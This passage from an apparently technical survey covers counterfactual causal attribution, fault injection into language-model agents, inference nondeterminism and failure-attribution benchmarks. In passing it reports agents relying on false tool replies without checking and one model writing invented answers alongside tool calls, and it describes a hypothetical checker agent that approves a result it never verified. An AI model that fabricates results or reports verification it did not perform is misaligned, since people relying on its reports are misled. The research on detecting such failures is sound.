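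The method gives the lowest value in the range because it has a property that Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. Under this property, a different action can change the observed outcome to another one only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. The correction multiplies the probability of success by 7/3 and that of failure by 3/7, so it can turn a failure into a success but not a success into a failure.

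Oberst and Sontag use an example with four outcomes to show how much depends on the mechanism:

| Outcome | Probability with the original action | Probability with the changed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A simple mechanism places the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point to determine which one occurs. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point lay between 0.25 and 0.5. With the changed action, outcome 3 fills exactly that interval, so it would certainly have happened. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 4 covers the interval and would certainly have happened instead. Both orders produce the same probabilities for every action, so no experiment can determine which is correct.

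Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the changed action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, and stability rules it out. The Gumbel-max model gives outcome 2 again with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23. That seems more sensible than either of the certain answers, but it rests on an assumption that cannot be tested with data.

### A simulated sepsis ward

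Oberst and Sontag tried the model on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient had four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. The possible treatments were antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, and ventilation. A patient died if at least three vital signs were abnormal at once, and went home once all four were normal and treatment had stopped. One patient in five had diabetes, which made glucose fluctuate more.

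A simulated physician who knew everything about the simulator treated 1,000 patients, choosing a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers removed glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated a Markov decision process from what remained, and computed the treatment policy that looked best in that model. They had set this policy up to do badly, and in the simulator it did much worse than the physician.

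The usual checks did not reveal this. One gave more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembled the new policy, and another simulated new patients with the estimated model. Both estimated better outcomes under the new policy than under the physician. The average over Gumbel-max counterfactuals was just as optimistic because it used the same estimated model.

The counterfactuals were useful only for individual patients. About 100 of the 1,000 patients had died under the physician's treatment, but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. When the researchers looked at the full record of one such patient, they found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had learned that patients usually go home when the three vital signs it includes are normal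 and treatment stops.

The prediction was wrong, and checking it exposed the flaw. Such a check works only if the reviewer has information that the model lacks, here the glucose readings. Oberst and Sontag planted the flaw themselves and present the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would find a flaw they did not expect. Accident investigators also have reason for caution, because a counterfactual run can look detailed and plausible even when the model behind it lacks the variable that mattered.

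### Ranges instead of one assumed mechanism

Several later studies adopted the Gumbel-max model. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) object that many other mechanisms fit the same probabilities, so conclusions drawn from this one may be wrong. They calculate the lowest and highest answers that any mechanism fitting those probabilities could give.

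Doing this directly is feasible only for tiny problems. Each way the random events could turn out corresponds to a complete list of what would happen after every action in every state, and with ten states and two actions there are 10²⁰ such lists. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same limits. They report that their method is 4 to 251 times as fast as the Gumbel-max model, which relies on repeated sampling.

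Without further assumptions, the limits are often 0 and 1, which are no use to an investigator. Lally and colleagues therefore keep counterfactual stability and add two rules. Observing an outcome must not make it less likely in the changed run, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't must not become more likely in that run. For the agent with success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, these rules lower the upper limit on the probability that the corrected action would have succeeded from 1 to 0.7. The corrected action normally fails 30% of the time, so after an observed failure it must fail at least that often.

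A small example shows that the Gumbel-max model breaks these rules. A process in state 0 could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, and it moved to state 1. Suppose it had been in state 1 instead, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the observed move, the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. The new rules allow neither to rise, and since the two must add up to 1, neither can fall. The difference is small here, but it can accumulate over a long run. The new rules are plausible but, like stability, cannot be tested with data.

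In October 2026 the same three researchers also accounted for uncertainty in the probabilities, which are estimated from a limited number of runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives limits that hold for every set of probabilities within the measured intervals and every mechanism that fits those probabilities and the paper's assumptions.

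More testing can reduce only one of the two doubts. If engineers measured the agent's success rates in 100 runs per action, the 95% intervals would be about 0.21 to 0.39 and 0.61 to 0.79. At the ends closest to each other, the original action fails 61% of the time and the corrected one 39%, so the lower limit of PN falls to (0.61 − 0.39)/0.61, or 0.36. With no assumption about the mechanism, PN could then lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1. More testing would bring this range back towards 0.57 to 1 but would not narrow it further.

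The 2026 method also searches for the smallest number of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result under every remaining possibility. This is a cautious form of the but-for test. If changing one action is enough, the investigator has a strong case that this action caused the failure, provided the model includes the relevant variables. An action may still have been the cause even if the search finds nothing.

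### Several decision makers

Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents act, because each may react to what the others do. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue that the Halpern–Pearl definition can lead to blaming the wrong agent in teams whose members act step by step, each seeing only part of the situation.

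In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

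Triantafyllou and colleagues start instead from a smallest set of changed actions that would have prevented the failure, taking into account how the agents react. An action in this set belongs to the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run. If the agent would have known something different, the action is only a *contingency*, a condition that has to hold for the other changes to work.

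An older measure of responsibility, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, divides the number of an agent's actions in a cause by the total number of changes needed. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest value over all causes. If one different action by one agent would have prevented the failure, that agent's degree is 1. If two agents each had to act differently, each has a degree of 1/2. The degrees need not add up to 1.

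This measure gives agents an incentive to persist in error, because doing so lowers their degree of responsibility. An assassin who poisons a drink has a degree of 1 if he has no second plan, but only 1/2 if he would have tried again, because saving the victim would then take two changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this incentive by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of the total. They also average over many causes instead of using only the highest value.

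One test of the definitions used a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. In a simple five-round game that ended 0–0, there were 19 combinations of causes and conditions, each a minimal way for the team to have won. Most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the calculation included more of the alternatives and conditions, although the game and the list of causes stayed the same.

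In half of the games with 12 actions by the team, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted as causes at least two actions that the researchers would have called contingencies. Correcting such cases changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. The researchers judged the errors by their own criteria, so the results indicate how much the choice of definition matters but not which definition is best.

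### The cost of finding every cause

The 2022 experiments covered every alternative, which quickly becomes impractical. In a run with 50 decisions and ten alternatives to each, there are about 2.3 billion ways to change four decisions, and each needs its own counterfactual run.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search that concentrates on promising changes and skips any set of changes that contains a smaller set already known to work. In a ten-round version of the card game Euchre, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most 420,000 steps, whereas an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion for a single game.

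That result holds only when the random draws are known. When they were unknown, the researchers used the Gumbel-max model to infer ten possible sets of draws for each game, calculated the responsibilities for each set and averaged them. In more than three quarters of runs, the largest error in any player's degree of responsibility was at most 0.25. An error of 0.25 is enough to confuse a player who was half responsible with one who was three quarters responsible. More computation would not have removed these errors, because the record of a game did not contain enough information about the draws.

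## Injecting faults into language-model agents

Language-model agents give different results from run to run even when nothing is changed, so an engineer who compares their success rates with and without a fault can easily mistake random variation for an effect of the fault.

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives its instructions, the user's request and a record of everything done so far. It then writes either an answer or a *tool call*, such as a request to look up a flight. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. Some agents also keep notes from earlier conversations in a *memory*, or exchange messages with other agents.

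Faults can enter this loop in several places. For an agent that changes flight bookings, they might look like this:

| Where the fault enters | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | It confuses two date formats |
| Instructions | They omit the rule that some tickets can't be changed |
| A tool's reply | The booking system reports success but has changed nothing |
| Memory | A note says the user prefers economy, but they now prefer business class |
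| Another agent's message | The list of free seats is missing |
| Hardware | A flipped bit corrupts a number in the processor or a message on the network |

The memory example comes from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which also injects altered facts and inaccurate summaries.

As with a car's false perceptions, the same faulty message can have many causes. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 3,780 runs to trace how lower-level disturbances, such as network faults, appear to an agent. One disturbance could produce several kinds of faulty message, and different disturbances could produce the same kind. Injecting the faulty message itself is often simpler than reproducing its cause. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects faults into messages between agents, model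 calls and tool calls, and records matching runs with and without the fault.

### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the program usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. At a setting called temperature 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Even at this setting, running the same prompt again often produces different output.

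The scores come from very long sums, and because of rounding, the result depends on the order in which the terms are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the result is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, although their exact total is zero.

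Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation mainly to the server's load. People often attribute the changing order to a processor's many cores finishing at unpredictable times. Some programs do add numbers in the order they arrive, but the lab points out that generating text with a language model normally doesn't involve this.

A server processes requests from many users together, in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one sum among several cores and then combine their results. In the example, a single core adding from left to right would get 1,000. If two cores split the sum, one might hold the 1,000 while the other adds the 4s, and combining their results would give 1,010.

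If the server received exactly the same requests from everyone, it would give the same answers again. But a user can't see or control other people's requests, and the user's log doesn't contain them, so for that user the model is non-deterministic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses.

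A tiny change in a token's score affects the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the next token, the answers split over Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so the answers diverged further after each split. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

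For an agent, the changed word might be part of a search query, so the search returns different pages and the agent continues from those. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents fixing real software problems and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points.

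### What repeatable output costs

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant programs to do this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the work, slowed by only about 20%.

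Making one user's results repeatable can also slow the server for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needs repeatable results, the whole batch has to use the slower programs, and in its test the server's output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each stage of the work to a repeatable size, so that most of the faster programs can stay in use.

Two widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable modes, but these don't remove all variation. *Vosti* (2026) requires every run with the same model, set-up, prompt and random state to produce bit-for-bit identical scores. Its tests varied the batch size, the way the server divided long prompts and whether it reused earlier work, and both servers' repeatable modes produced mismatched scores. Most such mismatches probably leave the text unchanged, but one can change it when two possible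 next tokens have nearly equal scores, and a long run gives more chances for this to happen.

### Faulty agents and faulty messages in teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six teams. In *linear* teams, each agent passes its work to the next. In *flat* teams, all the agents talk to each other. *Hierarchical* teams combine the two, typically with one agent that judges the others' work. The researchers made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or by intercepting its messages and inserting errors, by default into a fifth of the lines.

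The teams wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged pairs of answers. On average, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams, although the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top sees several versions of the answer. But there were only two teams of each type, and they differed in size and instructions. One linear team and one flat team were tested only on coding, the task that suffered most, and this may have exaggerated the differences between the types.

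Some injected errors improved the result. In one case, the researchers added an obvious error to a function that an agent had already written incorrectly. Another agent noticed the new error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. The largest improvement, 12.1%, came from a debating team that judged 80 pairs of answers. This was the best result among about 70 combinations of team, task, model and method, and the researchers report no repeated runs in the main text, so it could well be chance. The large losses are less likely to be chance. Injected errors cut one linear team's success rate on 164 programming problems from 76.2% to 43.3%. The rate rose again to 75.0% when the researchers told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector to correct their messages.

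Zhou and colleagues tested faults in the messages rather than in the agents. They made more than 29,000 runs with 100 tasks, three team structures and three model configurations. That is about 32 runs for each combination of task, structure and model, shared among all the types of fault and all the places where they injected them. In 15,882 runs, the fault reached the agent it was meant for:

| What happened after the fault | Share of runs |
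|---|---|
| No recorded consequence, and the task succeeded | About 11% |
| It changed the team's work, but the task succeeded | 9% |
| The task failed | 80% |

The last row includes any runs that would have failed without the fault. It also averages results from flat teams, which succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, and from sequential and hierarchical teams, which succeeded in about 3%.

This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchical teams did best. The flat teams' advantage came almost entirely from faults in the last handover, when one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. If that message never arrived, the success rate was about 66 points higher in flat teams than in the others. For faults at earlier stages, the difference was less than one point. The flat teams could often get the evidence by another route, much as the judge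 in Huang's hierarchical teams could compare several answers. In both studies, a team coped best when the agent making the final decision had a second source for the same information, which a label such as "flat" or "hierarchical" does not reliably indicate.

Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the rest was still readable and the next agent carried on with incomplete evidence.

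### False replies from tools

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on problems people had reported. They used a language model to classify 57,240 online discussions about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They then injected faults in the same proportions: 71% error messages, 19% wrong or malformed replies, and 10% late or missing replies. Most of the faults lasted for the rest of the run.

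The experiment tested two models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, with three runs of each combination per condition. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most agents still finished, but with worse answers. Between 7% and 19% of runs were unaffected, depending on the model and framework. Masking can't explain all of these, because no fault was triggered in 12.2% of runs, in some cases because the agent answered without using a tool. When the runs with no triggered fault were excluded, the average score fell by 67% instead of 60%.

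These figures measure how much damage such a mixture of faults does, but not how often tools fail. People are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears when they try again, so the mixture is probably harsher than everyday use.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed a single detail in the agent's first tool call, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. The study compared 1,085 pairs of normal and faulty runs across seven models. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the faulty ones. Agents got 516 tasks right in the normal runs, but got 286 of those wrong in the faulty runs. The other 230 stayed right, possibly because the agent noticed the error and called the tool again, or because the faulty call never ran.

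An agent that never uses its tools can look very robust in such a test. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 94.9% of the tasks wrong without the fault and 95.4% with it. In 165 of its 175 runs with the fault, it executed no tool call, often because it wrote an invented answer together with the call. The results also depended on how the answers were marked. Gurram's main figures come from a program that checked each answer against what the tools should have returned. A panel of three language models, which compared the answers with descriptions of the tasks, found a rise of only 2.5 points in the same 1,085 pairs.

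More recent models also accept false replies. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, tested five agents in simulated airlines and shops, using models that included GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. They ran three of the agents three times on each case and the other two once, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults. These are the results from the first runs:

| False information | Runs in which the agent relied on it |
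|---|---|
| A return flight dated before the outbound flight | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong type of payment | 89 of 150 |
| The wrong version of an ordered product | 47 of 58 |
| "Success" for a booking change that was never made | 101 of 141 |

In the first case, the same reply contained the outbound date, so every agent could see the evidence against the false date. In the last case, an agent could discover the truth only by looking up the booking again, so whether the false reply misled it depended largely on whether it checked. GPT-5.6 Luna checked in all 29 of its runs before relying on the reported success, and it was misled once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked and was misled in all 30. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to look again, the number misled rose from 76 to 115 out of 115.

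Even the same agent did not always check at the same point. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the agent saw the contradicting evidence before using the false information in one run, but saw it afterwards or not at all in another.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A wrong answer after an injected fault may have nothing to do with the fault. To check for this, in *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) corrupted the memory of an assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations and pictures. For each corruption, they did a second run in which they reordered the sentences in the same notes without changing any facts. They also restored the correct fact after each wrong answer and asked again. Of 267 wrong answers, 209 became right, 55 were chance changes or also occurred with the harmless edit, and three stayed wrong. Without these checks, the researchers would have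 wrongly blamed the corrupted fact for about a fifth of the wrong answers.

The harmless edit serves as a control, because it disturbs the agent without introducing a fault. The experiment with driverless cars and hallucinations had no such control. Iannillo and colleagues included one by also sending tool calls through their injection program with the faults switched off.

Gurram ran each condition only once, but the pairs can still be used to allow for chance. In 286 pairs only the faulty run was wrong, and in 47 only the normal run was. The fault is unlikely to have helped in many of those 47, so most of them are probably ordinary variation, and similar variation must account for some of the 286. Subtracting the 47 from the 286 leaves 239 pairs, or 22% of the total, which is a fair estimate of the fault's average effect. This doesn't identify which of the 286 wrong answers the fault caused.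 Even two identical runs of one model at temperature 0 got different marks on about 15% of tasks.

For a single task, an engineer has to run the agent many times with the fault and many times without it, then compare the success rates. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time without the fault and 60% with it. With only three runs of each, the faulty agent will do better 24% of the time and equally well 32% of the time.

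The number of runs needed depends on two choices. *Significance* of 5% means that if the fault has no effect, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. *Power* of 80% means that if the effect is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For these values, the standard formula uses the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

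A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so an engineer should plan for about 360 runs per condition, or 720 in total. Smaller effects require many more runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 70% from 65% takes nearly 1,400 runs per condition, while telling 70% from 40% takes only about 40.

Running each task both with and without the fault can reduce the number of runs needed if the engineer tests many tasks, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that the agent gets the same result either way. If 15% of tasks fail only with the fault and 5% fail only without it, about 155 pairs of runs are enough to detect the 10-point difference in failure rate. However, 360 runs of one task measure the fault's effect on that task, while one run each of 360 tasks measures its average effect across similar tasks.

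Iannillo and colleagues ran each model 225 times with faults. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but the 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to 9.3 points, so the larger model may be no worse at finishing. Far fewer runs would have been enough to detect the drop in the average score from 8.08 to 3.23.

### What repeatable output would and would not cure

If the server running the model always gave the same output for the same input, engineers could replay a failed run with one change, such as correcting a tool's false reply, and see whether the run then succeeded. The tools would also have to be repeatable, but a website may have changed since the original run. Two agents working at the same time may also send their messages in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version can change the numerical results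 even when repeated runs on one machine agree.

But a change can alter the result for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Correcting a date also changes the text that the model reads, and any change in the text can affect which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Even if the model always gives the same output for the same input, reordering the notes in a memory could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Engineers would still have to test many harmless variations of the same input to find out whether the false date itself makes failure more likely.

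Repeatable output can also hide rare failures, just as fixing a planner's random seed can. If a rare choice at one token leads an agent to delete the wrong file, repeated tests may never show it, but a user who words the request a little differently may still trigger it.

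## Finding the step that caused an agent's failure

Engineers know where a fault is when they inject it themselves, for example as a false tool reply. When an agent fails in ordinary use, they have to find the fault in a log that may run to more than a hundred steps, several of which may look wrong. Finding the agent and the step responsible is called *failure attribution*. It takes people a long time, so since 2025 several research groups have tried to automate it with language models.

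### A benchmark of 184 failed runs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by agent teams. The teams had tried to answer questions from two public collections, such as which gyms lie within five miles of a museum in West Virginia. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team for the question, and the logs of these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browser and a file reader. Their logs have between 5 and 130 steps.

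Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent and one step as responsible for the failure, gave a reason, and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked labels made by another. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, for example, the expert had to visit the same pages to check whether the fact was there.

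Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the same agents and steps in three ways:

- **Whole log:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

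These are the percentages of correct answers when the model also saw the right answer to the team's question:

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: exact step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

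Without the right answer, all three methods found the exact step in the short logs less often than a random guess would.

Giving the model the whole log at once works best for identifying the agent at fault, probably because the model can compare all the agents' behaviour. The other two methods become less reliable as the log gets longer. If the model checks the log step by step and wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, it has only a 22% chance of reaching a mistake at step 50. Repeatedly halving a 128-step log to find the mistake takes seven decisions, and if each is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

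Every method became less accurate as the logs got longer. In Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, the methods hardly ever identified the exact step that caused the failure, but their accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell less.

Zhang and colleagues also counted near misses. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five of the labelled one 43% of the time, compared with 5% for the exact step. But allowing five steps either way usually means accepting between six and eleven steps instead of one. A random guess finds the exact step 4.2% of the time in these logs, so it would come within five steps between a quarter and just under half of the time. The 43% may therefore be no better than chance.

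The three methods did better at the easier task of identifying which agent was most often responsible for failures. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each correctly identified the web-browsing agent. That may be all an engineer needs to decide which agent to improve first, although the test was not hard, since it compared only four agents.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

In Who&When, the responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Write τ for the run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z for the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The responsible step is then

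min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition in their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step after which the team can no longer succeed:

min { t : every possible continuation of the first t steps ends in failure }

The two can identify different agents. Suppose a team of agents has to find the price of three nights in a hotel that charges 210 euros a night. The Searcher misreads the price in one run in ten. The Checker opens the hotel's page and corrects a wrong price four times out of five. The Writer, whose job does not include checking, opens the page once in a hundred times. Everything else always works. The last column of this table shows the chance, after each step of a failed run, that the team will still give the right answer.

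| Step | What happens | Chance of success from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner divides up the task | 98% |
| 2 | Searcher opens the hotel's page | 98% |
| 3 | Searcher reports 120 euros a night | 80% |
| 4 | Planner asks for the price of three nights | 80% |
| 5 | Calculator answers 360 euros | 80% |
| 6 | Planner asks Checker to compare the price with the page | 80% |
| 7 | Checker approves the price without opening the page | 1% |
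| 8 | Planner asks Writer for an answer | 1% |
| 9 | Writer writes "360 euros" | 0% |
| 10 | Planner sends the answer | 0% |

Under the Who&When definition, the Searcher caused the failure at step 3, because with the right price the team would have answered 630 euros. Chen and colleagues would instead blame the Checker at step 7. They discuss a very similar case, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, and they hold the verifier responsible because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error.

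A fault tree would join the misreading and the missing check with an AND gate. The team fails in about 2% of runs, and engineers could bring this to zero either by making the Searcher read reliably or by making the Checker always open the page. The choice between steps 3 and 7 is therefore a convention about which of two joint causes to report. The choice still matters because engineers use the label to decide which agent to work on, and a reliable Checker would also catch other agents' mistakes.

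### What chance does to both definitions

The two formulas assume that the steps determine the outcome, but a language-model agent may act differently each time it continues from the same point.

Suppose an engineer corrects the price at step 3, reruns the rest, and the team succeeds. This proves little, because the Checker does its job 80% of the time, and the team would then succeed even with the wrong price left in place. If the correction made no difference, a streak of successful reruns would have to reach 14 before its probability fell below 5%. Reruns from step 4 with the Planner's harmless request reworded would also succeed 80% of the time. Testing a correction at step 7 takes far fewer reruns, because the team almost never recovers from a skipped check.

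Zhang and colleagues exclude luck by stipulating that the steps after the corrected one are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run the responsible one, even if it did no harm, because everything after it is assumed to be correct. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adopts the Who&When definition but lets the later steps unfold without this adjustment. This is closer to what an engineer could test, but luck can again affect the result.

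The definition in TraceElephant has the opposite problem. A language model gives some probability to almost any continuation, so failure is hardly ever inevitable until the end. In the hotel example, the responsible step moves from 7 to 9 because the Writer still has a 1% chance of avoiding failure. An engineer could instead look for the step at which the chance of success falls below a threshold. A threshold of 5% gives step 7 and a threshold of 90% gives step 3, so the choice of threshold can determine which agent is blamed.

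Chen and colleagues deal with this by looking at the agents' roles. They count a later chance of rescue only if some agent has the explicit job of checking. The Writer's occasional checks don't count because checking isn't its job, so the answer is step 7 again. This works well for a team with clear job descriptions, but it makes the label partly a judgement about what each agent was supposed to do, which reruns can't confirm.

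*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction can fix, which is to choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Applied to chances of success, the same idea would score each step by how much correcting it raises the team's chance, instead of only judging whether the step caused the failure. For example, correcting step 3 might raise the chance from 80% to 100%, and correcting step 7 from 1% to 100%. An engineer can estimate these scores by rerunning the team of agents, although doing this for every step of a long log would be expensive.

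### How far people agree

Experts sometimes disagree about which agent and which step caused a failure, as expected when the definitions leave this much open. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues also report that the annotators divided the runs among themselves, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person had labelled at that point.

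*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that the question of which step caused a failure often has several acceptable answers. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts each read all 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, giving a reason and a better action for each. This took about 346 hours. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one. When one expert marked a step, each of the others had also marked it only about 48% of the time, on average.

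Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, which let the experts mark as many steps as they liked and gave them no shared rule for choosing among them. But the experts also disagreed about what the team should have done. In one example from the paper, two experts blamed different steps because one expected the team to start by searching the web and the other thought it reasonable to start by writing code.

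In and colleagues therefore score a model on how well it ranks the steps. A model gets the most credit when the steps that all three experts marked rank near the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked three times about each log, scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs and 0.79 on shorter logs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining three different models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

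The paper concludes that language models only seemed bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer, which is partly right. In the hotel example, a model that names step 7 gets no credit from a benchmark that accepts only step 3, although step 7 is a sensible answer. But a score of 0.44 on the longer logs leaves much room for improvement, even though the scoring rule gives credit for steps that only one expert marked.

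### Fuller records

Who&When logs include what each agent wrote but omit what it read. In the hotel example, such a log would show that the Checker approved the price, but not whether its instructions had described the price as already verified. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are impossible to attribute reliably from outputs alone.

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that repairs software. It records the full input to every step, the tools' replies, and the agent team's design and settings. GPT-4o was tested with a program that could look up individual steps as needed. With the complete record, it identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the exact step in 30%. With the same program but only the outputs, it identified them in 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered accuracy for the exact step to 19%,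 so most of the improvement in finding the step depends on the inputs.

Even with complete records, early mistakes are hard to find. For Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues divided the responsible steps into early, middle and late groups. Accuracy was 8% for the early group, 19% for the middle one and 52% for the late one. They suggest that a poor initial plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a late mistake usually leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

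### Tracing how an error spreads

Other researchers have kept the old logs and tried to reconstruct how information passed from step to step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe a method called CHIEF, in which a language model does the following:

1. It divides the log into subtasks and draws a graph of which subtasks, agents and steps depend on which others.
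2. It writes down what each subtask should have achieved.
3. It works backwards from the end, setting aside subtasks that met their goal and looking for suspicious agents and steps in the rest.
4. For each suspicious step, it asks whether the error came from an earlier step and whether the team later corrected it.

CHIEF also has a rule for agent teams that get stuck in a loop. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated error messages, and to the agent carrying out the instructions if that agent keeps failing while the planner tries new approaches.

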